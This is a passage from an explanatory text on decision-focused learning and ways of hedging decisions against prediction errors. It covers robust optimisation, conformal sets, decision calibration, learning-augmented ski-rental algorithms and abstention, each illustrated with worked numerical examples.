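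Large problems are also difficult because many methods run the optimiser repeatedly during training. Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition*, split a large problem into smaller ones that can be solved in parallel. Their approach consistently beat traditional decision-focused methods on knapsack and portfolio problems with up to eight times as many variables as usual. Zheng and colleagues tested their neural optimiser on two hard routing problems, the travelling salesperson problem and a version in which the traveller collects rewards within a travel budget. It consistently produced better decisions than ordinary training and took less time to train than the other decision-focused methods tested.

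Most of these tests generate data from a formula and compare decision-focused methods with a simple predictor that can't represent that formula. A better predictor is an obvious alternative to decision-focused training. Elmachtoub and Grigas also tried random forests, which can fit curved relationships, on the shortest-path task. With 100 or 1,000 records, the forests usually did worse than a linear predictor trained with SPO+. With 5,000 records, they did about as well, even though they weren't trained for the decision.

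### The case for two-stage training

When the model has the right form, ordinary training can lead to better decisions. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path tests, least squares did slightly better than SPO+ when the true relationship was linear or nearly so and the costs were noisy. For linear objectives, predicting the true average costs minimises both squared error and regret, so with enough data the two kinds of training should lead to equally good decisions. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) adds that squared error, like SPO+, has a guarantee that nearly minimal loss implies nearly minimal regret.

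According to Liu, decision-focused training can need more data in this situation because regret discards much of the information in a record. If one road took 30 minutes and another 50, regret depends only on whether the predictor ranked them correctly, while squared error uses both times. Discarding information helps a model that can't fit everything, but a model of the right form could have used that information.

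A developer can also train for the decision without changing the loss, by collecting data where the choice is close. In Liu's example with two routes, the right choice changes when the conditions number is near 1, so the useful records come from conditions between 0 and 2. Records from conditions above 4 mainly improve the forecast where the choice is already clear.

Ordinary training is also much faster. SPO+ runs the optimiser once per record in each pass, so a hundred passes through 1,000 records take 100,000 runs, while training on squared error takes none. On the shortest-path task of Lee and colleagues, ordinary training took 6 to 9 seconds, PEAR 24 to 38 and SPO+ 42 to 49. On the knapsack task, SPO+ reached the ten-minute limit every time.

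Finally, accurate predictions can serve many purposes. A navigation app uses the same predicted travel times to choose millions of routes and to tell drivers when they will arrive. Predictions trained for one decision may be useless for anything else, because regret doesn't change when every prediction doubles. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with two roads and 20 records, in which a straight line predicts each road's cost from a single input. Any pair of lines has zero regret if they cross at an input between 0.8 and 0.9 and the better road's line is lower on each side, even if neither line comes close to the recorded costs. They suggest combining the two losses to avoid such predictions.

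Lee and colleagues tested whether trained predictors could be reused when the constraints changed. They swapped the start and destination on the grid, reduced the knapsack's capacity from 0.5 to 0.3, and allowed short selling in the portfolios. Ordinary training performed best on the changed grid and portfolio problems. The older decision-focused methods did much worse on the grid than before, probably because they had learned which links the old best routes used and little about the others. On the knapsack, the decision-focused methods kept their advantage.

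### Failures that this training can't repair

Calculating the SPO+ loss requires the true outcome of every part of every possible plan, because the loss depends on which plan would have been best. Road sensors can provide this data for traffic, but hospital records don't show how a patient kept on the ward would have done in intensive care. The regret of that decision is therefore unknown and can't be used for training. If a second model fills in the missing outcomes, its errors become part of the training target.

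The SAHELI project, which used machine learning to support a maternal-health programme, faced this problem. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes how the project's developers trained a predictor to increase the number of participants who listened to the programme's health messages. They used records made under one policy to estimate what each new policy would have achieved, then adjusted the predictor to raise that estimate. This brings the training closer to the programme's real goal, but the records limit how accurate the estimate can be. The optimiser's curse also applies, because training favours predictors whose results happen to be overestimated.

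With decision-focused training, the chosen option can still turn out worse than predicted, and more so if the training no longer aims for accuracy. A different loss function also can't recover information missing from the data, such as how audiences overlap or how unmeasured wing designs perform.

Failed constraints are a partial exception. Zheng and colleagues assume a fixed rule for correcting a plan that turns out to be impossible, such as leaving out stops when a trip would exceed its time limit. They measure regret after the correction, so a plan counts as bad if correcting it is likely to make the result much worse.

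The standard methods also assume that nobody reacts to the decision. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) argues that dropping this assumption fundamentally changes the learning problem. In the example of the two roads into a town, a predictor whose forecasts always favor road A has zero regret on the old records, but an app that uses it to direct every car will still jam that road.

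## Protecting decisions against prediction errors

Decision-focused learning tries to shift the predictor's errors to where they do little harm. Bayesian shrinkage and conservative surrogates leave the predictor alone and change how the decision uses it, by correcting estimates that look too good. Robust optimisation, decision calibration, algorithms with predictions, and abstention also accept an imperfect predictor, and each has a guarantee that covers only some kinds of failure.

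### Planning for the worst plausible case

Robust optimisation replaces each predicted value with a set of plausible values, called an uncertainty set, and picks the option with the best worst case. Suppose the predicted times are 30 minutes for a freeway and 33 for a back road. The freeway is less predictable, so its plausible times range from 18 to 42 minutes, and the back road's from 30 to 36. A two-stage pipeline would select the freeway, but robust optimisation would select the back road because its worst time is 36 minutes instead of 42.

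As long as the true times lie in the set, the drive takes at most 36 minutes. If both predictions are right on average, this guarantee adds an average of three minutes a day to the drive.

The method is most useful when a small error can make a plan fail. In the earlier ferry example, if the free road could plausibly take longer than the 60-minute deadline allows, a robust planner pays for the toll road and catches the ferry.

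The robust choice limits the worst travel time but can still lead to large regret. The back road could take 36 minutes on a day when the freeway takes 18, a regret of 18 minutes. The freeway's largest possible regret is only 12 minutes, when it takes 42 and the back road takes 30. A planner who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should therefore take the freeway, even though the robust choice is the back road. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) builds its uncertainty sets around regret instead of prediction error for this kind of planner.

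The shape of the set also matters. If each of a route's 20 segments could take half a minute longer than predicted, a set that allows all of them to do so at once adds 10 minutes to the route's worst case, while one that allows at most five slow segments adds 2.5. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) lists limits of this kind among the standard designs, along with ellipsoids and flat-sided sets. If the set is too large, the planner avoids good options because of combinations of errors that almost never happen.

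### Sizing the set from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the size of the set so that it contains the truth with a stated probability. It works with any predictor and needs only past cases that the predictor was not trained on. For the two routes and a probability of 90%, it could work like this:

1. The planner collects 99 past mornings with measured times for both routes.
2. For each morning, the planner divides each route's prediction error by the typical error on that route, which is 8 minutes for the freeway and 2 for the back road in the training data. The larger of the two ratios is the morning's score.
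3. The planner sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 1.5.
4. Each route's range is its prediction plus or minus 1.5 times its typical error. This gives 12 minutes either way for the freeway and 3 for the back road, as in the example above.

If the new morning is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case both times are within their ranges. This argument doesn't require the errors to follow a normal distribution or the predictor to be accurate, although a bad predictor produces wide ranges.

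Robust optimisation can change the choice of route here only because the errors are scaled by route. If the planner added the same margin to both predictions, the routes would rank in the same order by worst case as by prediction.

The score also has to cover all the options together. If a planner gave each of ten routes its own 90% range and the errors were independent, all ten ranges would contain the true values only about 35% of the time. The optimiser would then tend to choose routes whose upper limits were too low, which is another case of the optimiser's curse. A similar problem arises when a developer tries several predictors and keeps the one whose ranges lead to the best decisions. *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (2025) offers a fast method for choosing the predictor and another that preserves the guarantee with limited data. *Learning Polyhedral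 Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) instead describes how to learn a shape for the set that leads to the best decisions while still containing the true values often enough.

The 90% is an average over all mornings. If the planner chooses the freeway on one morning in five, the ranges could fail on half of those mornings, hold on all the others and still be right 90% of the time. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) explains that the ordinary method doesn't prevent this because the choice of action depends on the ranges, so the cases in which an action is chosen are not a random sample.

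The guarantee weakens under distribution shift because new mornings no longer resemble the earlier ones. If the errors are normally distributed and roadworks double their spread, a range built to contain the true value 90% of the time contains it only 59% of the time. Recomputing the range from newer errors would correct it, but only after some mornings with the larger errors. An optimiser that designs new options causes a similar shift. For example, the errors on recorded wings are a poor guide to the errors on the unusual wings that a search will propose.

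### Predictions that are right for each action

Decision calibration deals directly with the problem that errors may be concentrated in the cases that receive a particular action. A predictor is decision-calibrated if its predictions are right on average among the cases sent to each action. In symbols, if Y is 1 when a patient has a disease and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the predicted probability, then

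the average of (Y − p̂) over all cases that receive action a is 0, for every action a.

Suppose a clinic has to decide which moles to remove. Removal costs 1. A malignant mole costs another 5 if the clinic removes it and 10 if it doesn't. Removal is then worthwhile when the chance of malignancy is above 20%. The clinic has four equally large groups of patients:

| Predicted chance | Actual chance | Decision |
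|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Leave |
| 15% | 12% | Leave |
| 30% | 36% | Remove |
| 50% | 44% | Remove |

The predictor is not calibrated in the ordinary sense, because none of its four predictions matches the actual rate, but it is decision-calibrated for this clinic. The average predicted chance and the average actual chance are both 10% among the moles the clinic leaves and both 40% among those it removes.

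A clinic that trusts these predictions forecasts its average costs correctly. It expects an average cost of 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the moles it leaves and 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 for those it removes. The actual averages are the same, so the expected disappointment is zero. The clinic also couldn't do better by switching all the moles that get one action to the other, for example by leaving all those it now removes.

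The guarantee doesn't extend to a clinic with different costs. A clinic that removes moles only when the predicted chance is above 40% would remove only those in the last group, where the prediction is 50% and the actual chance is 44%. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore ask for predictions that are right on average for every decision-maker with at most a given number of actions, whatever their costs. With such predictions, the clinic also couldn't do better by using the rule of another of these decision-makers, such as a different threshold.

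*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that, for a yes-or-no outcome, ordinary calibration already gives this assurance to everyone who acts on the predictions. The equivalent standard is harder to meet for outcomes with many categories, because it requires the right frequencies for every combination of predicted probabilities. With seven skin conditions and probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 combinations, and each must have enough patients to check. Under decision calibration, a clinic with three possible actions has only three averages to check. Zhao, Kim and colleagues prove that the data needed to check or achieve decision calibration grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and categories.

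The correction algorithm looks for the decision rule whose groups have the largest average errors. It shifts the predictions in each group by that group's average error, then repeats the search until no rule's groups have large average errors. In a test with images of skin lesions, the original predictor was about 90% accurate, but decisions based on it generally led to much larger losses than it predicted. About five rounds of correction nearly eliminated this difference. The decisions improved only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The correction also helped, but less, in a test with everyday images in 1,000 categories.

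The result fits the theory, because decision calibration removes disappointment but much less of the regret. A predictor that gave every patient in the example the overall average of 25% would also be decision-calibrated. The clinic would remove every mole at an average cost of 2.25, exactly as predicted, although telling the groups apart would have lowered the average cost to 2. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is not the same as accuracy.

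More detailed predictions can improve decisions. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) used records of 110,204 hospital admissions to compare two calibrated predictors for deciding which patients a hospital should check first for sepsis. One sorted patients into only two levels of risk and ordered them randomly within each level, while the other used finer levels. The finer predictions consistently led to lower costs from delayed treatment.

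Decision calibration doesn't protect individual patients, since the patients with a 36% chance in the example still receive a prediction of 30%. It doesn't hold under distribution shift, and it can't be checked without outcomes. It also assumes that the predicted quantity doesn't depend on the action, which is true of moles but not of job training. Finally, the method needs many cases for each action, so it can't help with a single choice among 10²³ groups of influential people.

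### Limiting the loss when the prediction is wrong

The guarantees of conformal prediction and decision calibration fail when the future doesn't resemble the data. *Algorithms with predictions*, a branch of computer science that has grown quickly since 2018, requires no assumption about where a prediction comes from. Its algorithms combine the prediction with a cautious rule that works without one, and they have two proven limits on how much worse their decisions can be than the best decision in hindsight. The limit for a correct prediction is called consistency, and the limit for any prediction, however bad, is called robustness.

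The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, without knowing how long the season will last. In hindsight, the best decision is to rent throughout if the season has fewer than 10 days and to buy on the first day if it has more. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This never costs more than twice as much as the best decision, because a skier who ends up buying has spent 19 in total, when the best decision would have cost 10.

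Trusting a forecast completely is dangerous. If it says nine days and the skier rents throughout, a season of 200 days costs 200 instead of 10. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, let the skier choose a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is at least b days, where b is the purchase price, the skier buys at the start of day λb. Otherwise the skier buys at the start of day b/λ. (Both are rounded up.)

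With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, this means buying on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one.

- If the forecast is long and correct, the skier pays 4 in rent and 10 for skis. The total of 14 is 1.4 times the best cost of 10.
- If the forecast is long and the season ends on day 5, the skier has paid 14 when renting would have cost 5, or 2.8 times the best.
- If the forecast is short and correct, the skier only rents, which is the best decision.
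- If the forecast is short and the season lasts 20 days or more, the skier pays 19 in rent and 10 for skis, or 2.9 times the best.

The general limits are 1 + λ for a correct forecast and 1 + 1/λ for any forecast, here 1.5 and 3. The actual figures are slightly lower because the skier buys at the start of a day. More trust lowers the first limit and raises the second:

| λ | Buying day after a long forecast | Buying day after a short forecast | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit if it is wrong |
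|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Between these extremes, the loss grows with the error. For λ = 0.5, the cost is at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost plus twice the error in days, and never more than 3 times the lowest possible cost.

No fixed rule can do much better. Suppose skis cost 1,000 and the skier wants to pay at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost when a forecast of a long season is correct. The skier can then spend at most 500 on rent, and so must buy by day 501. If the season ends on the day of purchase, the skier pays at least 2.99 times what renting would have cost. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, confirm that the trade-off in the table is the best possible as the purchase price grows.

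Choosing the buying day at random improves the trade-off. With a high purchase price and the same limit of 3, the average cost after a correct forecast is at most about 1.22 times the lowest possible cost, instead of 1.5 times. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) describes a method that lowers the cost further by using a predicted probability for every season length instead of a single predicted length.

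Kumar and colleagues simulated the fixed rule with λ = 0.5, a purchase price of 100 and seasons of 1 to 400 days. On average, it beat the best random rule that uses no forecasts until the standard deviation of the forecast errors reached 200 days. The simulated forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, so this test was easier than the worst case the theorem covers.

The skier has to set λ before knowing how good the forecast is. Shen and colleagues replace this overall level of trust with a calibrated probability p that the season will last longer than b days. Under their rule, the skier rents for b days before buying if p is at most 0.8, and for b × √((1 − p)/p) days otherwise. If skis cost 10 (b = 10), the skier rents for 5 days when p is just above 0.8, for about 3.3 days when it is 0.9, and not at all when it is 1. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected ratio of the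 skier's cost to the lowest possible cost is at most 1.8. If they aren't, the loss can be unlimited, unless the skier allows for some calibration error and accepts a higher average cost.

Shen and colleagues tested their calibrated rule on records of New York's Citi Bike scheme, where a rider can pay by the minute or buy a day pass. They compared it with the cautious rule, a rule based on yes-or-no predictions and one that uses conformal ranges for the length of the ride. With predictions from a small neural network, the calibrated rule had the lowest average cost. Conformal ranges can leave out information that would help the rider choose. If a ride has an 80% chance of being long, a 90% range must include both short and long rides, so it doesn't show the rider that a long ride is more likely. The records don't identify riders, so the test used single rides to represent a whole day's riding.

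This kind of protection needs a cautious rule to fall back on and a separate proof for each problem. Tossing a coin to choose between the cautious rule and trusting the predictions completely doesn't work, because half of an unlimited loss is still unlimited. To schedule jobs of unknown length on a computer, Kumar and colleagues divide the machine's time between running the job with the shortest predicted length and giving all jobs equal time. With an even division, the total waiting time is at most four times the lowest possible, even if every prediction is wrong.

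Zhao, Tang and colleagues note that the guarantees usually leave out the resources needed to make and update the predictions, and that guarantees for separate components don't automatically combine into a guarantee for the whole system. In some problems, even a tiny error can undo much of the benefit of a good prediction. A fallback is also only as good as the cautious rule it relies on. In the example of the hidden group of valuable people, the best rule without usable predictions was little better than guessing, so a guarantee relative to that rule would hardly help.

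### Acting only on a clear lead

A system that uses abstention acts on its predictions only when the best option's predicted lead is larger than the plausible error in that lead. Otherwise it asks a person, gathers more data or keeps current practice, which is the cautious rule in many organisations.

Suppose a job centre predicts that a new course will raise employment by 3 percentage points more than its current one, with an error band of 5 points either way. The true difference could be negative, so the centre keeps the current course. It would switch if the predicted difference were 8 points, because the true difference would then be at least 3. If the 5-point band applies to each course's predicted result instead of the difference, the new course has to lead by more than 10 points, because its predicted result could be 5 points too high and the current course's 5 points too low. Regret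 can reach twice the prediction error for the same reason.

If the band contains the true gain 95% of the time, at most 5% of the centre's decisions will be harmful switches. If it switches in only one decision out of ten, though, up to half of those switches could be harmful. This caution also makes the centre miss some improvements. With a band of 5 points, it will usually reject a course whose true gain is 4.

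*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) develops this idea for policies that may defer to an expert or a trusted baseline. It also connects abstention with "safe policy improvement", the search for a policy that is better than the current one with high probability.

Xu and colleagues' system for AI agents uses a simple form of abstention. It leaves out the written skill when the predicted gain isn't positive or when it has no comparable past tasks, but it doesn't require the gain to exceed an error band. On medical calculations, one of the three agents, GLM-5.3-Flash, succeeded in 88.3% of tasks with this rule, compared with 83.3% when it always used the skill and 78.4% when it never did. The rule also used 41% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than always using the skill, not counting the collection of past results. On programming tasks, another agent, Qwen-Turbo, succeeded in 47.4% of tasks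 with the rule, compared with 51.4% when it always used the skill, but it used 49% fewer tokens.

A second opinion doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents whether a skill would be useful, the agents answered yes for over 91% of tasks in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. People may not be much stricter. In the Swiss refugee trial, placement officers followed nearly all the recommendations, although about half were drawn at random.

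Abstention also depends on an error band that reflects the actual size of the errors. In the example of refugees in two cities, models trained on fresh data all make the same mistake. A band based on how much these models disagree would be very narrow, so the system would reorganise the placements with no benefit. A band based on actual errors in the city that rarely received refugees would be wide enough for the system to abstain.

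### Trying options before choosing

Of these responses, only gathering data can supply missing information. It also means that the theorems about optimisation from samples no longer apply, because they depend on the set of records being fixed.

Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points or lower it by 6. On average it adds 2 points, so a hospital that must decide now should adopt it, gaining an average of 20 successes among the next 1,000 patients. The hospital could instead give the new treatment to 100 patients and the old one to another 100, and adopt the new one only if it does at least 2 points better. With success rates near 50%, this trial leads to the wrong choice about 13% of the time. The average gain for the next 1,000 patients is still about 40 successes, twice as many as without the trial. The 200 patients in the trial would have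 about 2 fewer successes on average than if they had all received the new treatment.

Testing the options that the optimiser is about to choose is often worthwhile, because their predictions are the most likely to be too high. In the wing-design experiment at medium load, redirecting the search after each simulation was far more reliable than simulating only a final shortlist.

Xu and colleagues measure the gain from a skill by running the same agent on the same task with and without it. They then predict the gain on a new task from the gains on similar past tasks. Their limit on the prediction error has three parts: how much the past tasks differ from the new one, how much the task descriptions fail to capture, and chance variation between runs. More runs reduce only the third part. For six equally similar past tasks, each run once with and once without the skill, this part alone is 1.1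 at 95% confidence, which is more than the largest possible gain of 1. With 100 pairs of runs per task, it falls to about 0.11. A system that acted only on predicted gains above the limit would almost never use a skill without far more testing. The measured results come from a rule that lacks this guarantee against prediction errors.

Some options are too slow, expensive or dangerous to test, and a one-off decision has no later cases that could benefit from a trial. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only on a large scale. In the example of the two roads into town, sending 20 more cars down road A adds only 0.4 minutes to the drive, so the trial looks like a success. Sending every car that way causes a jam.
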